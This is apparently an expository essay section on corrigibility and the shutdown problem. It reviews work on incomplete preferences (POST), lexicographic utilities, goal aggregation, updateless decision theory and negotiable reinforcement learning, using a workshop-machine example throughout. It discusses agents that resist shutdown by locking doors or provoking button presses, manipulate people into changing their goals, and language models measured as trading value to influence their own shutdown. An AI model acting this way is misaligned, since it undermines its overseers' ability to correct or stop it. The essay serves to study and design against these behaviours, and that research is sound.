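*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) applies incomplete preferences to the shutdown problem. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions that ends when the agent shuts down. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". Length plays the role that the instruction plays in the workshop, since pressing the shutdown button makes the trajectory shorter.

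By Thornley's definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Suppose the workshop machine can work for one day and make 30 bowls (X), work for two days and make 40 bowls (Y), or work for two days and make 50 bowls (Y+). It always chooses Y+ over Y, but chooses at random between X and Y, and between X and Y+. A single utility function would need u(X) = u(Y) and u(X) = u(Y+), but also u(Y+) > u(Y), which is impossible.

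If an agent has complete preferences, improving one of two tied options breaks the tie, which is why a fixed offset stopped working when the kiln changed. Under POST, the agent still lacks a preference between trajectories of different lengths, however much one of them improves.

Outside simple examples, an agent can rarely be sure when it will shut down, so it has to choose between lotteries over lengths. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a rule he calls Neutrality+. If X and Y both give some probability to the same finite set of lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

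Σ_l u(X | l) > Σ_l u(Y | l).

Here u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that the trajectory has length l. An ordinary agent would multiply each term by the probability of that length. This agent leaves those probabilities out, so it acts as if it couldn't affect when it shuts down.

The machine in the earlier example could lock its door, or provoke people into pressing the button, by giving up 2 of its 30 bowls. If a safe shutdown is worth c, leaving the door open scores c + 30, while locking it or provoking people scores c + 28. The machine therefore does neither, whatever the value of c. With the joined function, it did neither only when c was between 25.5 and 30.5.

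Any offset for a particular length adds the same amount to both sides of the rule, so it doesn't affect the machine's choice. The scale for each length does matter when one tool is better for short trajectories and another for long ones, because the choice then depends on how much a bowl counts at each length. The lengths therefore still have to be compared, even though the design leaves them unranked.

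### Is Neutrality+ a single utility function?

According to Thornley, agents that satisfy POST have complete preferences in deployment. Although the sum in Neutrality+ gives each option a number, no fixed utility function over trajectories has an expected value that always ranks options the same way as the sum.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the machine receives any clay. If it gets none, it makes no bowls and the chance that someone presses the button is 0.5. If it gets clay, it can make 30 bowls with the door open or 28 with the door locked. Locking the door lowers the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1. Once the clay has arrived, leaving the door open scores c + 30 and locking it scores c + 28, so the machine leaves it open.

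Now suppose the machine has to commit itself before the coin toss. If it plans to leave the door open, then half of the cases with no press are cases with clay, so the expected number of bowls given no press is 15. If it plans to lock the door whenever it gets clay, the figure is

(0.5 · 0.9 · 28) / (0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.5) = 18.

The machine therefore commits to locking the door. An agent that maximized one fixed function wouldn't switch like this, because both plans lead to the same result without clay, so that result can't affect which plan is better.

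Before the coin toss, locking the door looks good because it makes "nobody pressed the button" a sign that the clay arrived. The same wishful thinking led the agent described by Soares and colleagues to build an arm that pressed the button after bad luck. The problem doesn't arise if the machine decides about the door only after the coin toss, but it could if the machine can commit to a decision beforehand.

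### Training an agent to choose at random

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents to satisfy POST. In their main example, an agent moves around a grid with coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The run ends after 4 moves unless the agent steps on a button that delays the end by another 4 moves. The best coin it can collect is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long run.

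The agent plays a series of runs in the same grid, but can't remember earlier runs or tell which run it is in. In run i, a coin of value c earns a reward of

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here n is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The researchers set λ to 0.9. If the agent picks the same length in its first two runs, its second reward is multiplied by about 0.95, and if it switches, by about 1.05.

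Switching is therefore better, but an agent with no memory can't deliberately alternate, so its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect the best coin available. The researchers prove that these rewards always make such a policy optimal.

Dividing by m puts short and long runs on one scale, as counting fractions of a full order did for cups and bowls. The researchers tried leaving out this division in a grid where one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other offered a coin whose value they varied. The agents still chose between the lengths fairly randomly when the second coin was worth anything from 0.1 to 10, so the scale only has to be roughly right.

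The researchers measured the agent's usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice between lengths, which is 0 if it always picks the same length and 1 if it picks each of two lengths with equal probability.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then tested whether this behaviour carries over to situations the agents hadn't met in training. They trained neural networks on 976 grids, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new grids. They also trained a language model to read a written description of such a grid and choose one of five courses of action.

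| Agent | Test | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, standard rewards | Same grid | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Simple agent, new rewards | Same grid | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Neural network (PPO), new rewards | New grids | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Neural network (A2C), new rewards | New grids | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model, new rewards | New descriptions | 1.0 | 0.96 |

On the new grids, the PPO networks scored 11 per cent higher on usefulness than networks trained with standard rewards, and the A2C networks scored 18 per cent higher. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random prevented overfitting to the training grids.

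These tests don't show directly whether an agent would give something up to affect its shutdown. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested this with two language models, Qwen and Llama. Before training, Qwen gave something up to influence its shutdown with an average probability of 0.62, and Llama with 0.42. Training lowered these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. Giving something up was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on almost none afterwards. But an agent that satisfied Neutrality+ would never give something up merely to change when it shuts down, so both models still fell well short of that standard.

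### What randomness costs

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that an agent trained this way gives up too much. In the first grid, it collects coins worth 2 half the time and 3 the other half, for an average of 2.5, while an agent that always took the longer run would get 3. If the coin in the longer run were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100. The measure of usefulness does not reflect this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same run length. The researchers chose this measure because an agent that maximized its total would prefer longer runs.

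In deployment, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ wouldn't choose its actions at random, but it still wouldn't give anything up for more time. Suppose the workshop machine's battery is failing and replacing it means making one fewer bowl. If replacing it only makes a longer working life more likely, the machine won't do it, even if many more orders are waiting.

The same paper also questions whether incomplete preferences are necessary. Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent shutdown. One condition is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it tampered with the button. But if the histories an agent ranks include people's requests, it can prefer to keep working when nobody asks it to stop and prefer to stop when somebody does. The paper compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but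 drops it when told to. In the terms used for the workshop, such an agent has a single utility function over pairs of instruction and result.

Thornley accepts that an aversion to resisting shutdown is worth training, but worries that the training might fail because whether an action counts as resistance depends on what people want. Manipulating a user to avoid shutdown counts as resistance, for example, but avoiding it by satisfying the user doesn't. He expects choosing randomly between trajectory lengths to be easier to train because it is a much simpler pattern. This seems a good reason to use POST as a backup, though a single function might still be able to describe the behaviour we want.

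### Can someone exploit the gaps?

An agent with incomplete preferences can make trades that leave it worse off. Suppose the workshop machine has agreed to work for two days and make 50 bowls (Y+). Someone offers it one day's work and 30 bowls (X) instead. It has no preference between the two, so it accepts half the time. If it accepts, the same person offers it two days' work and only 40 bowls (Y). It has no preference between X and Y either, so it again accepts half the time. It therefore has a 1/4 chance of ending up with Y, although it could have kept Y+.

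Critics worry that an agent would foresee such losses and complete its own preferences to avoid them. It might then prefer longer trajectories and resist shutdown.

Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. For example, the agent could refuse Y whenever it has already turned down Y+. Some philosophers consider this irrational because they think a preference between two options shouldn't depend on what happened earlier. Thornley answers that a designer only needs an agent that can behave this way, whether or not it is rational. This answers the claim that the agent must complete its preferences, but developers would still have to train it to keep to its plans.

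Another possible rule is that the machine keeps its current option unless a better one is available. It would then refuse X and keep Y+. Thornley points out that some choices have no obvious current option.

People's preferences can be incomplete too, which matters when a machine learns from them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers someone who has to choose between two answers from a language model but can't compare them. If she sees the same pair again, she may choose differently, so she looks unreliable. As the off-switch game showed, a robot has less reason to defer to people it considers unreliable. Forcing people to choose could therefore make a robot less likely to defer to someone who hasn't made a mistake.

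### Functions in order of priority

With lexicographic utilities, a second function matters only when options tie on the first, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. We could give the workshop machine a first function that is 1 if it obeys a request to stop and 0 if it doesn't, and a second that counts bowls, so that no number of bowls would make up for disobeying.

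The same paper proposes such an ordering for shutdown. The agent's preference about shutdown depends on the instruction, so that shutting down is better after "shut down" and staying on is better after "don't shut down". This preference takes priority over the task. "Non-Archimedean" in the title means that one difference in utility can be larger than any finite multiple of another. The paper also suggests that a developer's instructions to a language model could take priority over a user's in the same way.

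If the machine makes at most 30 bowls and always knows the outcomes of its actions, a single function can replace the ordering. We give obedience a weight of 31 and add the number of bowls. Obeying and making nothing is then worth 31, while disobeying and making 30 bowls is worth 30. In general, a weighted sum works if the higher function has finitely many values and the lower one has a limited range. The weight must make the smallest step in the higher function worth more than the whole range of the lower one.

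If the higher function can take any value between 0 and 1, there is no smallest step between its values, and there may be no single function that represents the ordering. Suppose the higher function is a safety score s, and the lower one is 1 if the machine fills its order and 0 if it doesn't. If a function U represented this ordering, U(s, 1) would be greater than U(s, 0) for every s, so we could pick a fraction between the two. If t is a higher safety score than s, then U(t, 0) must be greater than U(s, 1), so the fraction for t must be larger than the one for s. We would therefore need a different fraction for every number between 0 and 1. But there are more such numbers than fractions, so U can't exist.

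Uncertainty causes a similar problem even when the higher function has only two values. Suppose a faster controller lets the machine make one more bowl but has a 1 per cent chance of failing to obey. With a weight of 31, the expected loss from disobedience is 0.31, which is less than the bowl is worth, so the machine takes the faster controller. A weight above 100 would prevent this, but if the controller failed only one time in a million, the weight would have to be above a million. A machine with a true ordering would refuse both controllers. It would also give up all 30 bowls to reduce the chance of disobedience by one in a million, so in an uncertain world the lower function might hardly ever affect its choices.

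### Five functions for a corrigible agent

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes an agent with five "utility heads". In order of priority, they reward it for deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. He calls the combination lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum,

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

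with weights that decrease from α₁ to α₅. If the task reward lies between −B and B, his proof for a single round requires these gaps:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B·α₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + B·α₅

α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)·α₅

The number c_min, which lies between −1 and 0, sets how large a penalty for irreversible effects the proof can rely on. It serves the same purpose as the smallest step in the previous example. If B is 30 and c_min is −0.5, weights of 213, 150, 122, 121 and 1 satisfy all three conditions.

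A single function can therefore replace the separate ones in Nayebi's agent. The function ranks histories that include the agent's moves, its messages and the person's response. It rewards deference directly, since U₁ is 1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts at once or shuts itself off. Waiting is worth more than anything the agent could gain from the task, so it waits even if it thinks it knows better, whereas the robot in the off-switch game waited only if it expected to learn something from a person who was reliable enough.

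This also avoids the problem with small probabilities, at least for deference. In the one-round game, the agent can act, wait or shut itself off, and it knows which it is doing, so it never has to weigh a small chance of failing to wait against a better result.

Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can make an agent that maximizes total reward corrigible in every environment where shutting down earns nothing, tampering earns more than any ordinary action, and some catastrophes earn a positive reward. The proof shows that an agent can't be corrigible if its rewards favour the wrong things. The utility functions can still be combined, as they are in Nayebi's own agent, which maximizes one weighted sum with terms that count against those things.

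Separate functions can still help during training, since developers can train and check each one on its own. Nayebi extends his results to many rounds and to agents that build other agents. If the learned functions contain small errors and the agent's planning is slightly suboptimal, the probability that it violates a safety condition remains limited.

### Averaging present and future goals

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks how people should make decisions that will change what they value, such as choosing a career. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that they maximize a weighted average of the utilities of their present and future selves. Goldstein uses this proposal in *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* to design agents that let people change the agents' goals.

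Suppose the workshop machine has the cup function and the speaker offers to replace that function with the bowl function. If the machine refuses, it makes 10 cups, which score 10 under both its present and future functions. If it accepts, it makes 30 bowls, which score 0 under the cup function and 30 under the bowl function. If the machine weights its present and future functions equally, accepting is worth 15 and refusing is worth 10, so it accepts. If it judged the change by its present function alone, it would refuse.

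| Change to the machine's function | Value of refusing | Present function's value of the change | New function's value of the change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups to bowls | 10 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Bowls to cups | 30 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Bowls to bowls worth 10 each, with 20 bowls lost | 30 | 10 | 100 | 55 |

In the second row, the machine refuses to switch from bowls to cups. No weights can change this, because even if only the new function counted, accepting would be worth 10 and refusing 30. Goldstein recognizes that people may have to "sweeten" a new function by making its goal worth more. If each cup were worth 7, accepting would be worth 35 and the machine would accept.

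But sweetening brings back the motive to seek easy goals. In the last row, the machine can persuade the speaker to make each bowl worth 10 instead of 1. Persuading the speaker takes so long that the machine makes only 10 bowls instead of 30, but it does so anyway because the average is 55. Pettigrew raises a similar worry about people, who might choose whichever career would make them value the life it leads to.

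He suggests giving less weight to future selves whose values differ more from one's present values. Goldstein shows how to choose the weights so that the agent is indifferent to a change. In the first row of the table, this requires a weight of 1/3 for the bowl function, since 1/3 · 30 = 10. If a fault then limits the kiln to 15 bowls, the weight has to rise to 2/3, so the designer has the same problem as with a fixed offset. Because no weights can make the machine indifferent to switching from bowls to cups, this method works for fewer changes than compensation does.

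Goldstein also proposes averaging the functions only for actions that take little effort, and using the present function alone for the rest. Agreeing to the speaker's request is easy, so the cup machine would average the functions and agree. A long campaign to get an order for bowls takes effort, so the machine would judge it by the cup function alone, which gives it no value. But playing a recording of the speaker saying "bowls" might take almost no effort, so the machine might average there too. Goldstein acknowledges that an agent could use many small, easy manipulations, and hopes that penalties for sweetened functions would make them unattractive. He has only tentative ideas for measuring effort, such as counting the computing power each action uses.

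A commenter asked whether an ordinary agent with a more complicated utility function could behave the same way, and Goldstein agreed that the aggregate was such a function. This is true of a single decision. If a history records which utility functions the agent has had, we can define the history's utility as their weighted average.

However, Goldstein assumes that an agent gives no weight to its past functions, since otherwise people could never completely change its goal. Suppose the cup machine has accepted the bowl function and can now make either 30 bowls or a mixed batch of 8 cups and 25 bowls. Before the change, it values the 30 bowls at (0 + 30)/2 = 15 and the mixed batch at (8 + 25)/2 = 16.5. Afterwards, only the bowl function counts, so it makes 30 bowls. No fixed function represents both rankings. If the machine could bind itself before the change, it would commit to making the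 mixed batch, and so would not fully carry out the speaker's new order. If it kept giving weight to the cup function, one function would represent all its choices, but it would make the mixed batch even without binding itself.

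## Choosing one policy for all possible instructions in advance

An agent can choose a policy in advance, which is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. In the workshop, the observation is the word on the slip, and the best policy under the single function is to make whatever the word names. The machine would choose the same action if it waited to decide until it had read the slip.

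The two agree because a policy's expected utility is a sum with one term for each signal, and each term depends only on what the machine makes after that signal. Choosing in advance gives a different result only if what the agent does after one signal affects its utility under another.

### Can an agent that never updates learn what to want?

In the standard example of such a case, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 1/2 · 10,000 − 1/2 · 100 = $4,950. After heads, paying only loses $100, so an agent that decides using its latest information refuses, and therefore gets nothing after tails.

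Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should follow the policy that looks best from its starting beliefs, whatever it has since observed, so it should pay. The main argument for UDT is that an agent would commit to paying if it could do so before the toss.

But an agent that learns its values has to change what it pursues as evidence comes in, while an agent following UDT never revises the beliefs it uses to judge policies. In *Geometric UDT*, Abram Demski examines whether value learning conflicts with UDT. In his example, people value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability. An AI can fill the universe with either, and it will learn which one people value within three seconds of starting. A universe filled with what people value is worth 100 if that is rainbows and 90 if it is puppies, which are harder to make. A universe filled with the other is worth nothing.

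An AI that averaged the two functions too early, like the naive cake-or-death agent, would make rainbows regardless of what it observed. Demski instead represents the uncertainty as one utility function that counts either rainbows or puppies, depending on what people actually value.

| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
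| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Follow the evidence | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Do the opposite of what the evidence suggests | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judged by the AI's starting beliefs, the best policy by a wide margin is to use the evidence to find out what people value, and then provide it. The AI chooses this policy without ever revising those beliefs.

### Goals that reach into other worlds

That calculation assumes that rainbows count only in the world where people value them. Suppose instead that, if people value rainbows, the rainbows the AI would have made in puppy-world count as much as those it makes in rainbow-world, and that the same holds for puppies. Demski calls such goals "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to a researcher known as Diffractor.

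| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Follow the evidence | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Do the opposite of what the evidence suggests | 100 | 90 | 95 |

Now the AI always makes rainbows, even when it can see that people want puppies. An agent that updates would make puppies instead, because it would have ruled out the possibility that people value rainbows. The UDT agent still gives that possibility a probability of one half, and if people do value rainbows, rainbows in puppy-world are worth 100.

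Each expected utility in this table is twice what the policy would get from the average of the two utility functions. Averaging too early was a mistake for the cake-or-death agent because each of its goals counted only in worlds where that goal was correct. If goals count equally in every world, the average ranks policies correctly.

The workshop's function U(s, x) can't express a nosy goal because its inputs, the instruction and the product the machine actually makes, don't include what the machine would have made if given the other word. Expressing a nosy goal requires either a function U(s, π), whose inputs are the instruction and the whole policy, or outcomes detailed enough to include what would have happened. Armstrong's compensation for a change of goal also required outcomes of this kind.

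*Geometric UDT* treats a world as a list of which propositions are true, and a utility function as a rule that scores the list. A utility function for puppies might depend on whether there is a puppy at each location. A nosy function also depends on propositions about what the AI would have done in the other world. Demski calls these propositions "windows to other worlds". The other world needn't exist for this to matter. Someone in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, and the function could count the simulated puppies. Mathematics alone may be enough, since it contains descriptions of both worlds. The Game of Life, for example, is a simple mathematical system in which patterns of cells evolve on a grid. Someone who cares what happens in patterns that nobody has ever run on a computer already has nosy values.

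Beliefs can have the same effect even if each goal counts only in its own world. Suppose the AI thinks that a powerful being in puppy-world simulates rainbow-world and creates or destroys puppies depending on what the AI does there. The AI's actions in rainbow-world then affect the number of puppies in puppy-world, much as paying after heads affected the prize after tails.

Goals have to be very nosy to cause a problem in Demski's example. Suppose that, for each goal, a product in the other world counts k times as much as one in the goal's own world, with k between 0 and 1. Always making rainbows is then worth 1/2 · 100 · (1 + k), which exceeds the 95 from following the evidence only if k is above 0.9. But if puppies were much harder to make than rainbows, a smaller k would be enough.

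A customer who wants cups probably doesn't care what the machine would have made if he had wanted bowls. But many people think that cruelty would be bad even in a world whose inhabitants approved of it, so Demski doesn't want to give nosy goals a probability of zero. One commenter suggested telling the AI to make its own output match the values it observes, instead of trying to make those values prevail everywhere. This would restore learning, but it would misrepresent people whose values extend to other worlds.

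### A bargain between hypotheses

Demski's remedy is to treat the hypotheses about what people value as parties to a negotiation. He uses a rule by John Nash, who considered parties that each know what they will get if the negotiation fails. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over that fallback. With H_i for the hypotheses and π_b for the fallback policy, *Geometric UDT* chooses the policy π that maximizes

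Π_i [E(u | H_i, π) − E(u | H_i, π_b)].

The fallback is what an agent that updates would do. That agent could maximize expected utility given its evidence, or pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and act on it. Either way, a hypothesis gains influence over the fallback as it becomes more probable. The bargain is meant to give people at least as much as an updating agent would have, whichever hypothesis is true.

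Offsetting or scaling a utility function doesn't change which policy the formula picks, which is an advantage when joining utility functions. An offset cancels in each bracket, and a scale multiplies the whole product by a constant. The UDT agent, by contrast, chose rainbows only because 100 is more than 90. If we measured both goals as fractions of a full universe, all four policies in the second table would tie.

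Demski doesn't work out the bargain for his second table, but the calculation is short. Let t be the expected number of the two worlds that the AI fills with rainbows, from 0 to 2, and suppose that a partly filled universe counts in proportion. The policy is worth 100t if people value rainbows and 90(2 − t) if they value puppies. The fallback is to follow the evidence, which makes t equal to 1 and gives 100 and 90. The product of the gains is

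100(t − 1) · 90(1 − t) = −9000(t − 1)².

This is never above 0, and it equals 0 only when t is 1, so no trade improves on the fallback. The bargain stops the AI from always making rainbows. But doing the opposite of what the evidence suggests also makes t equal to 1, as does filling half of each universe with rainbows. All three policies score the same, so the AI has no reason to prefer following the evidence. A designer would have to add a rule, such as keeping the fallback unless another policy scores higher.

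The tie disappears if goals are slightly less nosy. With k at 0.95, the UDT agent still always makes rainbows, which gives an expected utility of 97.5, against 95 for following the evidence. But following the evidence is now the only policy that does at least as well as the fallback under both hypotheses. Suppose the AI gives a tenth of rainbow-world to puppies. This gains 8.55 if people value puppies and loses 10 if they value rainbows. Making up the 10 with rainbows in puppy-world would lose 9.47 if people value puppies, which is more than the 8.55 gained.

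The restriction to policies that leave neither hypothesis worse off is necessary because, as a commenter on the post noticed, two losses multiply to a positive number. When k is 0.95, doing the opposite of what the evidence suggests loses 5 under one hypothesis and 4.5 under the other. The product is 22.5, so without the restriction the formula would rank this policy above the fallback, whose product is 0.

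Trades become possible when each product is easier to make in the other world. Suppose the goals are fully nosy again, but a universe of rainbows is worth 150 in puppy-world and a universe of puppies is worth 120 in rainbow-world. Doing the opposite of what the evidence suggests then raises the utilities from 100 and 90 to 150 and 120, and both the bargain and ordinary UDT recommend it. People who value rainbows would live among puppies, and their compensation would be rainbows in a world that isn't real. This is hard to accept, but it follows from taking fully nosy goals at face value.

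### A different prior, and hypotheses that are opposites

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better under one hypothesis without doing worse under another. Demski notes that a Pareto-optimal policy always maximizes expected utility for some prior (a set of starting probabilities). The agent therefore still follows UDT, but with a "fair" prior instead of its honest one.

In the second table, the fair prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19, since 9/19 · 100 equals 10/19 · 90. Every policy then has an expected utility of about 94.7, including the policy of always making rainbows, so the bargain is optimal but not uniquely so. Choices depend only on the product of probability and scale, so we could also make the policies tie by keeping the even odds and raising the value of a puppy universe to 100.

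A second version of the formula raises each bracket to the power of the hypothesis's probability, which makes the result depend less on how we divide the possibilities. If we split the puppy hypothesis into two identical halves, the first formula counts its gain twice, but in the second the exponents of the two halves add up to the original exponent.

Neither version works well when hypotheses are exact or near opposites. Suppose one hypothesis counts puppies, another subtracts them, and a third counts rainbows. If the AI can add rainbows without changing the number of puppies, the gain might be 10 under the third hypothesis and 0 under the other two. The product of the gains is then 10 · 0 · 0 = 0, the same as for doing nothing. A commenter asked whether one conflicting pair spoils the whole bargain, and Demski agreed that it does.

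The difficulty affects even his own example. Under the puppy hypothesis, a policy is worth 90(2 − t) = 180 − 0.9 · 100t, which is its value under the rainbow hypothesis, 100t, multiplied by −0.9 and added to 180. Fully nosy puppy-lovers and rainbow-lovers want opposite things in both worlds, so they have nothing to trade.

If the set of hypotheses is broad enough to include the exact negative of every utility function in it, no policy can improve on another for all of them. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning techniques. He suggests that the policy might instead be Pareto-optimal for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes people's real values. He hasn't worked out how to choose the coalition.

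### Is it a mistake to always make rainbows?

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought always making rainbows was the right answer. The commenter reasoned that if neither goal depends on which world we are in, there is no point in finding out which one it is, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. The commenter suspected that the AI's behaviour looks wrong only because people don't treat their values as an unknown fact with a probability. On this view, people want to follow some good process for working out what to value, and a correctly built AI would do the same.

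Demski distinguished two meanings of "50 per cent rainbows and 50 per cent puppies". He agreed that the AI should make rainbows if this is the best description of what people want. But if people have definite values and are unsure what they are, he thought it best for them to get whatever they really value. The commenter replied that people seem to be back in the first case if they are sure their values are nosy, even if they don't know what those values are.

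Demski answered that filling the universe with rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe if people really love puppies. He compared his approach to a branch of statistics that looks for guarantees about a true value without assigning it a probability. He thought people should take an option they know is better by their true values, even if their explicit estimate of expected utility favours another.

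In the second table, however, no option is better in that sense. Compared with always making rainbows, following the evidence gains 90 if people value puppies and loses 100 if they value rainbows. Demski's guarantee holds only in comparison with the updating agent, and here the bargain only matches that agent. The commenter therefore seems right about the example as Demski describes it. Someone could still follow the evidence as insurance, giving up some expected utility to raise the worst result from 0 to 90, but that doesn't show that the UDT agent has miscalculated.

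### Two owners with different beliefs

Uncertainty about one person's values and disagreement between two people lead to similar mathematics. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two people who build one machine to act for both. They have different utility functions and beliefs, and they choose the machine's policy before it observes anything. They want a policy that is Pareto-optimal when each person judges policies by their own beliefs.

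For example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The cake will look either red or green to the robot, and Alice is 90 per cent sure of red while Bob is 90 per cent sure of green. Suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. By their own beliefs, each expects a utility of 0.9 · 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy to sharing the cake for 20 each.

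A robot that maximized a fixed weighted sum of their utilities after seeing the cake couldn't carry out this policy. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and halving it scores 20. Whatever the cake's colour, Bob gets it if r is below 1/3, Alice gets it if r is above 2/3, and they share it if r is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two divisions tie, and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but one of the players would still expect no more than 20.

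Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy has to shift the weights as observations arrive. The machine multiplies each player's starting weight by the probability that player gave to what the machine has seen. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the cake then scores 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. The machine also has to use each player's own beliefs to estimate how much a decision will benefit that player. If the players share beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is the fixed weighted sum that the economist John Harsanyi recommended.

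So no fixed weighted sum of the two functions represents the robot, but a single function can. Critch's proof invents a hidden fact B, which equals 1 or 2 and never changes. If B is 1, the world works as Alice believes and her utility function is the correct one. If B is 2, the same is true of Bob. The function is

U = 1[B = 1] · U₁ + 1[B = 2] · U₂,

which has the same form as the joined function for cups and bowls, with B in place of the instruction. The starting weights become the probabilities of the two values of B, and shifting the weights becomes ordinary learning about B.

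Critch calls B a fiction because it ties how the world works to what the machine ought to pursue. A red tint isn't evidence about who deserves the cake, whereas in the workshop, a word that is evidence about what the customer wants is also evidence about what the machine should make. Critch suggests that a person who implicitly combined several outlooks this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question when they were really settling a bet.

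Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the idea on a small grid representing a frozen lake. The first owner wants the agent to reach one goal and believes that its moves always work. The second wants it to reach another and believes that each move fails with probability 0.2. The agent set off towards the second owner's goal. Each successful move raised the odds in favour of the first owner's beliefs by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight in a row, the odds had risen about sixfold, and the agent turned towards the first owner's goal. When the researchers put the same agent on a lake where moves could fail, its first move failed. The first owner had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero permanently.

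An owner who loses such a bet may regret the agreement. Desai and colleagues used each losing owner's own beliefs to estimate how much reward that owner would expect as the run went on. The second owner expected to do well until the agent turned, when that expectation fell sharply. Such an owner may be tempted to end the cooperation, so the arrangement works only if both owners must keep to the policy they chose at the start.

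Critch's theorem doesn't settle how the owners should bargain. A policy that serves only Alice is also Pareto-optimal, so the owners still have to agree on starting weights, and the theorem doesn't factor in what each could get without an agreement. The owners might also misreport their beliefs or utilities to get a better deal. Demski's fallback policy addresses one of these problems for hypotheses about a single group's values.

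The theorem also assumes that each utility function scores only what actually happens, so what the machine would have done after other observations doesn't affect its choice. If Alice also cared about who would have got a green cake, her utility after red would depend on what the robot's policy would do after green, and shifting the weights would no longer be enough. If its owners had nosy goals, Critch's machine, like Demski's AI, would need outcomes that include the whole policy.

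### Two copies with different instructions

So far, the other instruction has existed only in a hypothetical world. But if a programmer runs the same program on two machines in one workshop, and a speaker says "cups" to one and "bowls" to the other, the world contains both instructions and the single function can represent only one of them.

*Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions* (Skalse, 2018) describes two copies of an agent, each trying to gain resources for itself, so the two push the world in different directions. If a utility function assigns a number to each state of the world, the copies have different utility functions even though their code is identical. In a comment, Robert Miles explained that the code contains a term like "me", so it doesn't assign numbers to states of the world until we specify which agent is running it. Another commenter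 compared the copies to clones who each want money in their own wallet.

"The instruction" works like "me" in the workshop. One solution is to add the machine's identity to the outcome. For machine j in world w, the function is

U(w, j) = u_{s_j}(x_j),

where s_j is the instruction that machine j received and x_j is what it made. Both machines can use this function, but the one that hears "cups" will compete for clay with the one that hears "bowls".

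Suppose there is only enough clay for 10 cups or 30 bowls, and each machine is equally likely to receive either instruction. If each takes half the clay, one makes 5 cups and the other makes 15 bowls. Before the speaker says anything, both machines run the same code on the same information, so they will choose the same policy. With raw counts, the policies have these values for each machine:

| Policy | Told "cups" | Told "bowls" | Expected utility |
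|---|---|---|---|
| Take half the clay | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Leave all the clay to the machine told "bowls" | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Leave all the clay to the machine told "cups" | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Machines that follow UDT leave all the clay to the one told "bowls". A machine that updates prefers, after hearing "cups", to take half the clay and make 5 cups rather than make none. Neither function here is nosy, since each machine counts only the products that fill its own order. The choices still affect each other, because what one machine does after "cups" determines how much clay the other has after "bowls".

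A commenter on Skalse's post argued that a very smart agent would do something similar as soon as it started, replacing its selfish goal with a sum of all the copies' goals, each weighted by the agent's probability of being that copy. The new function depends on everyone's instructions, but using it again requires comparing cups with bowls. If we count fractions of a full order instead, all three policies in the table are worth 1/2, so the machines have no reason to prefer any of them.

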